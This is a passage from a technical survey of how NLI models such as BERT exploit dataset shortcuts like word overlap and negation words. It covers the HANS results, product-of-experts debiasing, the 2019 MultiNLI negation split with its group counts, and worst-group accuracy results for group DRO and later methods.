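In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for a different shortcut, which is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Their dataset, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. Other pairs reuse an unbroken stretch of the premise, or a complete grammatical unit such as the clause after "if".

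BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it correctly labeled at least 95% of the entailed pairs in each of these three categories, but only 4% to 16% of the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would score 50%. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the negation stress test provides, because the models made the mistake the shortcut predicts and the sentences had no strange clause attached. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair.

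McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that fit the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so training did little to discourage the shortcut. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could classify these pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut, which is to predict contradiction when only the premise contains a negation. The negation attribute would not capture this cue because it records only words in the hypothesis.

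Later models did better on HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reported 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. The improvement depended on the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut, those with high overlap and no entailment. When Tu and colleagues removed these pairs, most models fell to about chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

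### Training against a graded score

The first remedies for annotation artifacts did not sort pairs by whether they contained a cue. He and colleagues instead trained a bias model, a classifier that sees only part of the information in a pair. One version saw only the hypothesis. They then fixed this model and trained a main model, which sees both sentences, on the two models' combined prediction:

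p_combined(label) = p_bias(label) × p_main(label) / Z

Z is the sum of the same product over the three labels, which makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. Training changes only the main model, to raise the combined probability of the correct label. At test time, the main model predicts without the bias model.

He and colleagues call the method residual fitting. The formula amounts to adding the two models' scores before they are converted to probabilities, so the main model learns the residual, the part missing from the bias model's scores. The same formula is also called a product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) developed it at the same time in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models together instead of one after the other.

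An invented example shows how an easily guessed pair loses influence. The hypothesis is "The ferry never left the harbour" and the correct label is contradiction. From the hypothesis alone, the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model, early in training, gives contradiction 0.50 and the others 0.25 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.45, 0.0125 and 0.0125, which add up to 0.475, so the combined probability of contradiction is 0.45/0.475, or about 0.947.

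With the usual loss, a pair pushes up the main model's score for the correct label with a strength of one minus that label's probability. For this pair, the strength would be 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 in standard training, but here it is 1 − 0.947 = 0.053, about a tenth as much. The table compares this pair with two others on which the main model is equally unsure.

| What the hypothesis suggests | Bias model's probability for the correct label | Combined probability | Push in standard training | Push with the bias model |
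|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A wrong label (0.90) | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.50 | 0.905 |

A cruder alternative to residual fitting is to delete every pair that the bias model classifies correctly. When He and colleagues did this with the hypothesis-only model, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 65.5%. With residual fitting, accuracy was 84.3%.

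The gains on difficult pairs were modest. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested BERT on the mismatched development pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier misclassified. Their product of experts raised accuracy on these pairs from 77.6% to 79.2%, with no loss on the full set. On the negation stress test, He and colleagues raised BERT's F1 for entailment only from 2.4 to 7.3, and one of their other two models got worse. They caution that the added phrases may affect models in ways unrelated to the cues, so this small gain is weak evidence about the method.

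The two groups got different results on HANS. He and colleagues found that training against the hypothesis-only model raised BERT's F1 on non-entailed overlap pairs from 7.8 to 79.8. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no benefit, as overall accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 61.9% for standard training. One possible reason for the difference is that He and colleagues trained BERT for eight passes through the data with residual fitting and four without it. Tu and colleagues later found that longer training alone improves results on HANS. The bias model also has to match the shortcut. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it word-overlap features instead, accuracy on HANS rose to 66.3%.

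The product assumes, as Clark and colleagues state, that among pairs with the same label, the cue is independent of everything else in the pair. Negation probably violates this assumption, since a worker who contradicts a premise with "never" often keeps the premise's other words. Clark and colleagues tested what can go wrong by adding to MultiNLI an artificial cue and a second mark that showed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias model on the unreliable pairs, so on its own it gave the label associated with the cue a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give 33%. The equivalent error with negation would be to give "contradiction" too low a probability because the hypothesis contains "never". A version that learned how much weight to give the bias model on each pair largely fixed this, giving that label 34.5%.

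### A score with no name and no group

A hypothesis-only bias model can combine every cue in the hypothesis. It can give "never" more weight than "any", factor in "because" and sentence length, and lower its confidence when the cues conflict. A yes-or-no attribute records only whether the hypothesis contains a listed word. Since negation words accounted for only a small part of what the 2018 classifiers had learned, the attribute leaves out most of the information that the bias model captures.

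A probability of 0.90 is not enough to tell which word or habit produced it, or whether the evidence was legitimate. He and colleagues acknowledge that their bias models may also pick up useful information about meaning, and Clark and colleagues note that reducing the influence of easily guessed pairs effectively shrinks the training data. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak model trained in the ordinary way as the bias model, so researchers don't need to specify a bias. This makes the method easier to apply, but researchers know even less about what the main model has learned to avoid.

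The score also does not provide a natural group on which to report accuracy. Researchers can test on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did, but a different classifier would select different pairs, and the selection mixes many cues. A fixed word list gives every research team the same groups. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, needs each training pair to belong to a group, and somebody must choose a cut-off before a score between 0 and 1 can be used to assign pairs to groups.

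## 2019: Six groups from three labels and four words

A training method that targets the worst group requires each pair to be assigned to a group. The bias models of 2019 gave every pair a score, but Sagawa and colleagues instead checked whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They took these words from the 2018 study of annotation artifacts. Combining the presence or absence of these words with the three labels gives six groups, which together make up the negation split.

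### Building the split

Sagawa and colleagues dropped the development pairs without a gold label, as users of MultiNLI normally do. According to Hugging Face's *multi_nli* dataset page, this leaves 392,702 training pairs and 19,647 development pairs, for a total of 412,349.

They marked every hypothesis that contains at least one word from the four-word list, regardless of the premise. The mark is the same whichever of the words appear and however often. Other negations, such as "not", don't count.

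The group sizes suggest how the matching works. The search must look for whole words, because a search for the letters "no" would also find "not", "know" and "another", and would mark far more than the 7.1% of hypotheses that have the mark. It probably ignores capitals too. By the percentages that Gururangan and colleagues published in 2018, "no", "never" and "nothing" together occur in at most 14.0% of MultiNLI's contradictions, but 16.3% of the contradictions in the split have the mark. "Nobody" accounts for some of the difference. The rest is probably sentences that begin with "No", "Never" or "Nothing", which the 2018 percentages seem to exclude.

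Grouping the pairs by this mark alone would not expose a model that relies on negation words. About 76% of the marked hypotheses are contradictions, so a model that answered "contradiction" to all of them would reach that accuracy, which does not look alarming. Grouping by both the mark and the label separates the pairs where that answer is right from those where it is wrong.

Sagawa and colleagues pooled the training and development pairs, shuffled them, and put 50% in a new training set, 20% in a validation set for choosing settings, and 30% in a new test set. They made a new split because the online leaderboards for MultiNLI's own test sets do not report accuracy by group, and the official development sets are small. If marked entailments are as common in the two development sets as in the pooled data, those sets contain only about 144 of them.

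The new test set has 886 marked entailments, so it gives a much more precise estimate of accuracy on them than the smaller set, which has 144. For a model that gets 70% of such pairs right, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points with 144 pairs (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 144)) and 1.5 points with 886. Two models that differ by three points would be hard to tell apart on the smaller set.

The new test set is larger than the official ones, but the training set shrinks from 392,702 pairs to 206,175, so a model sees about half as many examples from every group, including the rare ones. Scores on the split are also not directly comparable with published MultiNLI scores. The split mixes pairs from all ten genres, which removes the distinction between matched and mismatched test pairs. About 95% of the pooled pairs come from the old training set, whose labels nobody checked, so the new test set's labels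 are less reliable than the official ones.

Another possible difficulty is that the shuffle put pairs with the same premise in both the training and test sets. Workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, and the paper's description of the shuffle includes no step to keep them together. If the shuffle assigned each pair separately, about three quarters of the test pairs would share a premise with at least one training pair.

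With their code, Sagawa and colleagues released a file that records which set each pair belongs to and whether it has the mark. They warn that rerunning their script shuffles the data differently and produces a different split, so researchers who want comparable results have to use the file. The script also allows other attributes in place of the four words.

### The six groups

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the size of every group. The invented examples in the table all have the premise "The ferry left the harbour an hour late because of fog."

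| Label | Listed word | Example hypothesis | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No | The ferry left on schedule. | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| Contradiction | Yes | The ferry never left the harbour. | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| Entailment | No | The ferry was delayed. | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| Entailment | Yes | Nobody on the ferry left the harbour on time. | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
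| Neutral | No | The passengers complained to the crew. | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| Neutral | Yes | The crew said nothing to the passengers. | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |
| All pairs | | | 206,175 | 82,462 | 123,712 |

The three labels are almost equally common, but the groups are very uneven. In training, there are 44 unmarked entailments for every marked one.

Two kinds of training pair go against the cue. There are 3,513 pairs that have a negation word but aren't contradictions, and 57,498 contradictions that have no negation word. Sagawa and colleagues introduce the problem with contradictions without negation words as their example of a group that would suffer. But that group makes up 28% of the training pairs, so a model that did badly on it would also have poor average accuracy. Entailment and neutral pairs with a negation word together make up only 1.7%, so a model can fail on them with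 almost no effect on its average.

### How much the attribute reveals about the label

The counts show how much of the 2018 finding the negation attribute retains. It marks 11,158 + 1,521 + 1,992 = 14,671 training hypotheses, or 7.1% of the total. Of these, 11,158 (76.1%) are contradictions, but they make up only 16.3% of the 68,656 contradictions in the training set. The other 83.7% either contain no negation or express it with words outside the list.

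The best rule for guessing the label from the attribute alone is to choose "contradiction" for a marked pair and "entailment" for an unmarked one, since entailments are the largest unmarked group. This rule is right for 11,158 + 67,376 = 78,534 training pairs, or 38.1%, and for the same percentage of test pairs. Always guessing "entailment", the most common label, is right for 33.4% of training pairs, so the attribute adds 4.7 percentage points.

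Accuracy is a crude measure, because it registers a cue only when the cue changes the best guess. Mutual information also counts smaller changes in the probabilities. It is the average, over all pairs, of the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used to rank words, and it equals the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(label; attribute) = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

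H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For labels with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and three equally likely labels have log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The table gives the entropy of the labels in the whole training set and in its marked and unmarked parts.

| Training pairs | Share of all pairs | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Entropy of the label |
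|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 33.3% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 1.585 bits |
| Marked | 7.1% | 76.1% | 10.4% | 13.6% | 1.030 bits |
| Unmarked | 92.9% | 30.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 1.581 bits |

Weighted by their share, marked pairs contribute 0.071 × 1.030 = 0.073 bits of entropy and unmarked pairs contribute 0.929 × 1.581 = 1.469 bits. The sum, 1.542 bits, is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. The mutual information is 1.585 − 1.542 ≈ 0.043 bits, or 2.7% of the label's entropy.

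The figure is low mainly because the listed words are rare. Knowing that a pair is marked removes more than a third of the uncertainty about its label, but knowing that it is unmarked removes almost none, and there are 13 unmarked pairs for every marked one. Even if all 14,671 marked hypotheses were contradictions, the attribute would carry only about 0.12 bits of information about the label.

A hypothesis-only classifier trained by Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on MultiNLI's matched test set, where always guessing the most common label scored 35.4%. Its gain of 18.5 points is about four times the attribute's 4.7. The classifier was scored on that test set and the attribute on the reshuffled data, and the classifier also learned from the full training set. These differences probably don't explain much of the gap, because a rule with only two possible answers, based on a cue that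 93% of hypotheses lack, can gain little over guessing.

Fano's inequality allows the same comparison in bits. It limits how much uncertainty about the label can remain when a classifier has a given error rate. With three labels and an error rate e, the limit is h(e) + e bits, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For the hypothesis-only classifier, e is 0.461, so the limit is 0.996 + 0.461 = 1.457 bits. The labels of the matched test set have about 1.58 bits of uncertainty to begin with, so the hypotheses must carry at least 0.12 bits of information about them. That is nearly three times what the attribute carries, and the true amount is probably higher, because 0.12 bits is a lower limit from a simple classifier.

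### Why a rare cue can still sink a group

Although the average is only 0.043 bits, the cue can still do harm because it is much more informative in pairs that contain a listed word. A listed word occurs in 16.3% of contradictions and only 2.2% of entailments, so its presence multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 7.4.

A model that treats "nobody" as separate evidence can misclassify an entailment such as "Nobody on the ferry left the harbour on time." If the relation between the two sentences alone makes entailment twice as likely as contradiction, adding the word's weight from the training data makes contradiction 7.4 / 2, or 3.7, times as likely as entailment. To still answer correctly, the model would have to give entailment a probability of at least 88% against contradiction before taking the word into account.

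A model can pick up this tendency without answering "contradiction" to every marked pair. That rule would be right about 76% of the time, while BERT gets about 84% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs right. If BERT does about as well on marked pairs, it would lose accuracy by ignoring the premise and following the rule. The cue is useful to such a model mostly when it is unsure. A model that relies on negation should therefore do worse on marked entailments and marked neutral pairs, but still get some of them right, unlike in the invented example with 0% accuracy.

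Standard training does little to discourage a model from leaning towards "contradiction" when a negation word is present, because on pairs drawn from the same data this helps more often than it hurts. Getting all 886 entailment pairs with a negation word in the test set wrong, rather than all of them right, would lower a model's average accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

### What the groups made possible

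Because the groups are fixed, one researcher can report how many of the 886 marked entailments a model misclassified, and another can check the same pairs. Gururangan and colleagues had also released their Hard test pairs, but low accuracy on those pairs cannot be traced to any one cue. The groups also allow other summaries, such as the plain average of the six accuracies, in which the smallest group counts as much as the largest. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports this average next to worst-group accuracy to show whether a gain for one group lowers accuracy on the others.

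The attribute is also easy to annotate, because a word search is enough. Anyone can repeat the search on new pairs, although assigning a pair to one of the six groups also requires its label. In many other datasets, someone has to annotate the attribute by hand, which LaBonte and colleagues note can be expensive or raise privacy concerns.

For training, the groups provide a clear target. Standard training minimises the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Marked entailments have a weight of 1,521/206,175, or 0.7%. Group DRO instead minimises the largest of the six groups' average losses:

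minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of L(g)

L(g) is the model's average loss on group g. An invented example shows how the two targets can rank models differently. Model A has a loss of 1.20 on marked entailments and 0.40 on each other group. Model B has a loss of 0.60 on marked entailments and 0.45 on each other group.

| Model | Loss on marked entailments | Loss on each other group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
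|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.406 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.451 | 0.60 |

Model B halves the loss on a tiny group but slightly raises it on all the others. This makes its average loss higher, so standard training selects model A, while group DRO selects model B.

Finding the worst group anew after every change to the model would be slow, and Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each of the six groups. When it processes a pair, it multiplies the weight of the pair's group by exp(s × loss), where s is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that pair, in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gradually gain influence. For example, if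 two groups started with equal weights and had steady losses of 1.2 and 0.2, a step size of 0.01 would give the first group 2.7 times the weight of the second after 100 updates to each. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of passes through the data.

The algorithm requires each pair's group during training but not at test time, when the model receives only the two sentences. It accounts only for differences between the six groups, and within each group it minimises an ordinary average loss. Unmarked contradictions, for example, form a single group of 57,498 pairs. If a model gets most of these pairs right using another cue and fails on the few where that cue misleads, the group's loss can stay low.

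### Proportions set by the crowd workers

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in the same paper, by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. This let them put 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background in training and spread each kind evenly over land and water in the validation and test sets. Guessing the kind of bird from the background alone is right for 95% of the training pictures, compared with 38% for guessing MultiNLI's labels from the negation attribute.

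With MultiNLI they could only divide up existing pairs, so the workers' habits determined how strong the cue is and how many pairs go against it. The test set has nearly the same proportions as the training set, with marked entailments making up 0.7% of both. Reporting accuracy by group compensates for this imbalance in the score, but the small groups still have few pairs.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted twelve datasets by the kinds of imbalance in them. They distinguish a spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test data, from attribute imbalance, in which one value of the attribute is much rarer than another. They list Waterbirds under both and MultiNLI only under attribute imbalance. The counts fit that classification fairly well, since marked hypotheses are rare and the attribute is a weak predictor of the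 label overall. But the definitions assume that the imbalance disappears in the test data, and it remains in the reshuffled test set. A listed word is also strong evidence of contradiction when it occurs, so the marked pairs differ from the rest in more than rarity. Many researchers still treat the split as a test of spurious correlation, among them Holstege and colleagues, who used it in 2026 alongside Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the attribute.

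## 2019 to 2026: Worst-group results on the split

Sagawa and colleagues published the first results on the split in the paper that introduced it. BERT scored 66.4% on its worst group after standard training and 77.7% after group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. Most later work has tried to reach a similar worst-group score with fewer group labels. Published scores for the same method sometimes differ by several points, so a gap of that size between two methods may not show that one is better.

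### Why group DRO needs a short training run

Because group DRO minimises the largest of the six groups' average losses, it also limits how badly a model can do if the proportions of the groups change. The average loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the six losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also write the objective as:

minimise, over models, the maximum over mixtures q of Σ q(g) × L(g)

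Here q(g) is the share of group g in the mixture, which is the group weight that the algorithm updates during training. The shares add up to 1. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. BERT's loss is not convex, so the evidence for using the method on BERT comes from experiments.

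In those experiments, group DRO at first made almost no difference. A model as large as BERT can fit nearly every training pair if it trains for long enough, which brings all six group losses close to zero. A model with no loss on any pair minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so the two objectives no longer favour different models. The group weights also barely change. With a step size of 0.01, if two groups had steady losses of 0.002 and 0.001, the first would have only 1.1 times the weight of the second after 10,000 updates to each.

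The table compares 20 passes through the training data with three.

| Passes | Method | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Standard training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| 20 | Group DRO | 99.3% | 99.0% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| 3 | Standard training | 91.5% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| 3 | Group DRO | 86.1% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

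After 20 passes, the standard and group DRO models both got at least 99% of every group right in training but failed on about a third of the worst group in the test set. Group DRO relies on training losses, so it could not correct a weakness that appeared only on new pairs. After three passes, neither model could fit all the training data, so where the errors fell depended on the method. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.7 points higher than standard training's in training and 11.7 points higher on the test set.

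Stopping early is a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the model's squared parameters to the loss. A strong L2 penalty worked well with group DRO on the two image datasets, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.9% to 84.6%. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths between 0.01 and 10, and none did better than no penalty.

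They also proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because accuracy drops more between training and testing for small groups. With C = 1, this would add 0.026 to the loss for entailments with a negation word and 0.004 for those without one. They did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI, but later researchers used it there.

### Why fixed weights did not work

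Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which gives small groups more weight from the start by drawing training pairs from the six groups with equal probability. It came close to group DRO on the image datasets, but on MultiNLI it scored 81.2% on average and 64.8% on the worst group, both below standard training.

The group sizes may explain this. Each group supplies about 34,400 pairs per pass, so the model trains on each of the 1,521 marked entailments about 23 times per pass, but on each unmarked entailment only about once every two passes. Sagawa and colleagues thought that upweighting had overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it lowers a group's relative weight once the model has learned that group's pairs.

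There may also be no fixed weights that give the same result as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, some weighting of the examples has the group DRO solution among its best models, but they gave a counterexample showing that this can fail for other losses. A simplified version of the counterexample has two groups and three possible models. Model A has a loss of 0 on one group and 1 on the other, model B has the reverse, and model C has 0.6 on both. Group DRO selects C because its worst-group loss is the lowest. Under any fixed weights that sum to 1, C has a weighted loss of 0.6 and at least one of A and B has 0.5 or less, so weighting never selects C.

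### Which group fails

Later results suggest that models do worst on the rare groups, although Sagawa and colleagues had predicted that contradictions without negation words would suffer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used the same split and reported that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. Its BERT model had 65% accuracy on its worst group and 77% on the next-worst. If the worst group was the neutral one, the model scored at least 77% on contradictions without negation words.

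Marked entailments may sometimes be the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues found that standard training did similarly badly on marked entailments and marked neutral pairs, and they treated both as worst groups in one experiment. Sagawa and colleagues' standard errors fit the number of marked entailments in the test set (886) better than the number of marked neutral pairs (1,148). Either marked entailments were the worst group in 2019, or Sagawa and colleagues used the size of the smallest group to calculate every standard error.

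In both candidates for the worst group, a negation word suggests the wrong label. BERT would probably do worst on such groups if it used the word as a cue, though the sentence pairs in them could also be harder for other reasons.

Jones and colleagues also studied models that can decline to answer. They ranked BERT's answers by the probability it gave its chosen label and removed the least confident ones. When BERT answered only half of the pairs, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group but only from 65% to 75% on the worst. BERT was therefore confident in many of its worst-group errors. Either a strong cue or wrong labels in the data could produce such errors.

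Some labels in the split appear to be wrong. A model trained by group DRO became less accurate on two groups when it answered only the roughly one-fifth of all pairs on which it was most confident. Jones and colleagues read the 20 pairs from those groups on which the model was most confident and judged that 17 had the wrong label. Because they picked extreme cases, their result is little guide to how common wrong labels are in either group, but it does show that a model can lose points on the split for correct answers.

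### Training with fewer group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training pair. These labels are easy to obtain for MultiNLI but not for many other datasets, so researchers use MultiNLI to simulate the harder case by withholding the negation attribute from some or all of the training process. Most of the methods, including those described as working without group labels, still use group labels in the validation set to choose settings.

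Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice in 2021. The method briefly trains a model in the standard way, records which training pairs it gets wrong, and then trains a second model with extra weight on those pairs. It assumes that a model relying on a cue will fail mostly where the cue misleads. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, list its worst-group accuracy as 72.6%, compared with 66.4% for standard training, and its average accuracy as 78.6%, four points lower than standard training. LaBonte and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on the same split as 67.5%.

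The small size of the groups may explain why this method does poorly on MultiNLI. Marked entailments and marked neutral pairs make up 1.7% of the training data. If a model labels 66% of them and 82.8% of all pairs correctly, they account for only about 3% of its errors. Giving extra weight to errors would then mostly emphasise other difficult or mislabelled pairs. This is a rough estimate, because the first model's errors on its own training data could be distributed differently.

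Idrissi and colleagues (2022) argued for balancing the data in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One way is to discard pairs at random until every group is the size of the smallest. On the negation split, this would leave 1,521 pairs per group, or 9,126 in total, which is 4% of the training set. Another way is to balance only the three MultiNLI labels, which can be done without knowing which group each pair belongs to. These labels are already almost equally common, so balancing them changes little. LaBonte and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 68.0% for a version that reweights the labels and stops training early.

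### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a method called deep feature reweighting, which changes only a model's last layer. This layer combines the features computed by the rest of the network into scores for the labels. The method assumes that standard training produces useful features for every group but gives too much weight to those connected with the cue. It proceeds as follows:

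1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way.
2. Take half of the validation set and reduce every group to the size of the smallest. On MultiNLI this leaves about 306 pairs per group, or some 1,840 in total.
3. Keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new last layer on these pairs.
4. Repeat the last two steps with different random selections and average the resulting layers.

The other half of the validation set is used to choose the regularisation strength. LaBonte and colleagues list a published worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for this method and obtained 70.8% with their own version, which draws equally from the groups instead of discarding pairs. Both scores are below the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO, but the method needs no group labels for the training set.

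LaBonte and colleagues then tested whether retraining the last layer requires group labels. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, balancing only the labels worked nearly as well as balancing the groups. On MultiNLI it gave 64.7%, practically the same as the 64.6% without balancing. Since MultiNLI's labels are already balanced, any gain from retraining must come from a better mix of groups.

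They tried to get that mix without group labels by selecting pairs on which a model that had completed standard training disagreed with one that had stopped early. They measured disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities, and adjusted the last layer on the pairs with the highest values. This raised worst-group accuracy to 70.7%. Selecting the pairs on which the early-stopped model had the highest loss gave 73.3%, and selecting random pairs gave 65.0%.

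The selected pairs included more from the worst groups, but LaBonte and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the gains. In some runs on MultiNLI, a model adjusted on misclassified pairs got none of the held-out training pairs right, so it cannot have improved by learning their labels.

More ordinary data may help as well. When LaBonte and colleagues added the validation pairs to the training data, the worst-group accuracy of standard training rose from 67.4% to 69.2%. The gain is small given that runs varied by about two points, but it is consistent with another of their results. Holding back 5% of the data to retrain the last layer improved worst-group accuracy on their other three datasets but lowered it on MultiNLI, and they suspected that the main model had too little data. The 2019 split has only about half as many training pairs as the original corpus, so some of the weakness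 on rare groups may come from the split's design.

In 2023 Yang and colleagues used their SubpopBench benchmark to test 20 methods on twelve datasets, which they had sorted by kind of imbalance. They found that existing methods helped with some kinds but not others, and that choosing models by accuracy on the worst label, which requires no group annotations, was surprisingly effective.

### Probabilities in place of group labels

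Ghosal and Li used group labels only in the validation set. They trained a classifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a pair has the attribute, and applied it to the training set. Their method, PG-DRO, then divides each pair between groups. If the classifier gives an entailment pair an 80% chance of containing a listed word, the pair counts as 0.8 of a marked entailment and 0.2 of an unmarked one. The loss of group g becomes:

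L(g) = Σ p(g) × loss / Σ p(g) + C/√(Σ p(g))

The sums run over all training pairs, and p(g) is the probability that a pair belongs to group g. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

PG-DRO scored 81.0% on average and 78.9% on the worst group, compared with a worst-group score of 77.5% for ordinary group DRO. SSA, an earlier method that also estimates the groups but assigns each pair to only one, scored 76.6% on the worst group.

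Ghosal and Li explain their use of probabilities with the example of pictures whose backgrounds show both land and water. The negation attribute is not ambiguous in this way, because a hypothesis either contains a listed word or does not. If the probabilities help on MultiNLI, it must be for another reason. The classifier may, for example, give an intermediate probability to sentences with negations that are not on the list, but Ghosal and Li did not test this.

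### Results from 2026

A 2026 method uses no group labels, even for choosing settings. Holstege and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained on the features of an existing network. Training tends to produce small coefficients, so these classifiers rely more on features with high variance, which need only a small coefficient to have a large effect. If one feature has a variance of 25 and another a variance of 1, the first can have the same effect on the scores with a squared coefficient 25 times smaller. Whitening makes the features uncorrelated and gives them all the same variance, which removes this advantage.

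Holstege and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a cue with a large variance matched the label in 90% of training examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer irrelevant features than training examples. It is less clear that negation has a large variance. A yes-or-no feature present in 7.1% of hypotheses has a variance of 0.071 × 0.929, or 0.066, compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them. The variance inside a network also depends on how strongly the network represents the word.

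In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and compared several methods, some of which grouped examples by cues that a language model proposed. They measured worst-group accuracy on the matched development set instead of the 2019 test set. Neutral pairs with negation were again the worst group, and there were 87 of them. That is close to the 94 expected from their frequency in the 2019 split, so the negation attribute appears to be the same.

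Standard training scored 62.1% with BERT and 71.3% with RoBERTa. SCER had the highest score with BERT, 73.9%. It uses the negation attribute to constrain the network's internal features and focuses on the groups with the most errors. A product of experts with extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label scored 73.2%. Just Train Twice scored 62.4%, nearly the same as standard training with BERT.

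In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, retraining only the last layer reduced BERT's worst-group accuracy to 37.9%. They balanced the data over groups from several cues, so the result does not contradict the 70.8% that LaBonte and colleagues obtained with the negation attribute alone, but it does show that the method can be fragile. When Ravuru and Srivastava followed the original procedure more closely, BERT's overall accuracy on the matched development set was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs that differed only in random seed. RoBERTa's accuracy hardly changed between runs.

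They regard worst-group accuracy as a secondary result because the groups used for scoring overlap with the cues the methods were designed to counter. SCER, for instance, trains with the same attribute that defines the scoring groups. With BERT, it had the best worst-group accuracy but scored 59.6% on HANS, which tests for the lexical overlap shortcut, compared with 65.0% for the weighted product of experts.

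The table shows how much the conditions vary between published results. "2019 split" means that the score comes from its test set.

| Paper | Method | Model | Data scored | Group labels for training | Group labels for model selection | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard training | BERT | 2019 split | None | Validation set | 66.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Upweighting | BERT | 2019 split | Training set | Validation set | 64.8% |
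| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | BERT | 2019 split | Training set | Validation set | 77.7% |
| Ghosal and Li | Just Train Twice | BERT | 2019 split | None | Validation set | 72.6% |
| Ghosal and Li | PG-DRO | BERT | 2019 split | Validation set | Validation set | 78.9% |
| Ghosal and Li | Group DRO | BERT | 2019 split | Training set | Validation set | 77.5% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Standard training with balanced labels and added validation data | BERT | 2019 split | None | None | 69.2% |
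| LaBonte and colleagues | Just Train Twice | BERT | 2019 split | None | Validation set | 67.5% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Last layer, balanced groups | BERT | 2019 split | Half of validation set | Other half | 70.8% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Last layer, pairs chosen by disagreement | BERT | 2019 split | None | Half of validation set | 70.7% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Group DRO | BERT | 2019 split | Training set | Validation set | 73.5% |
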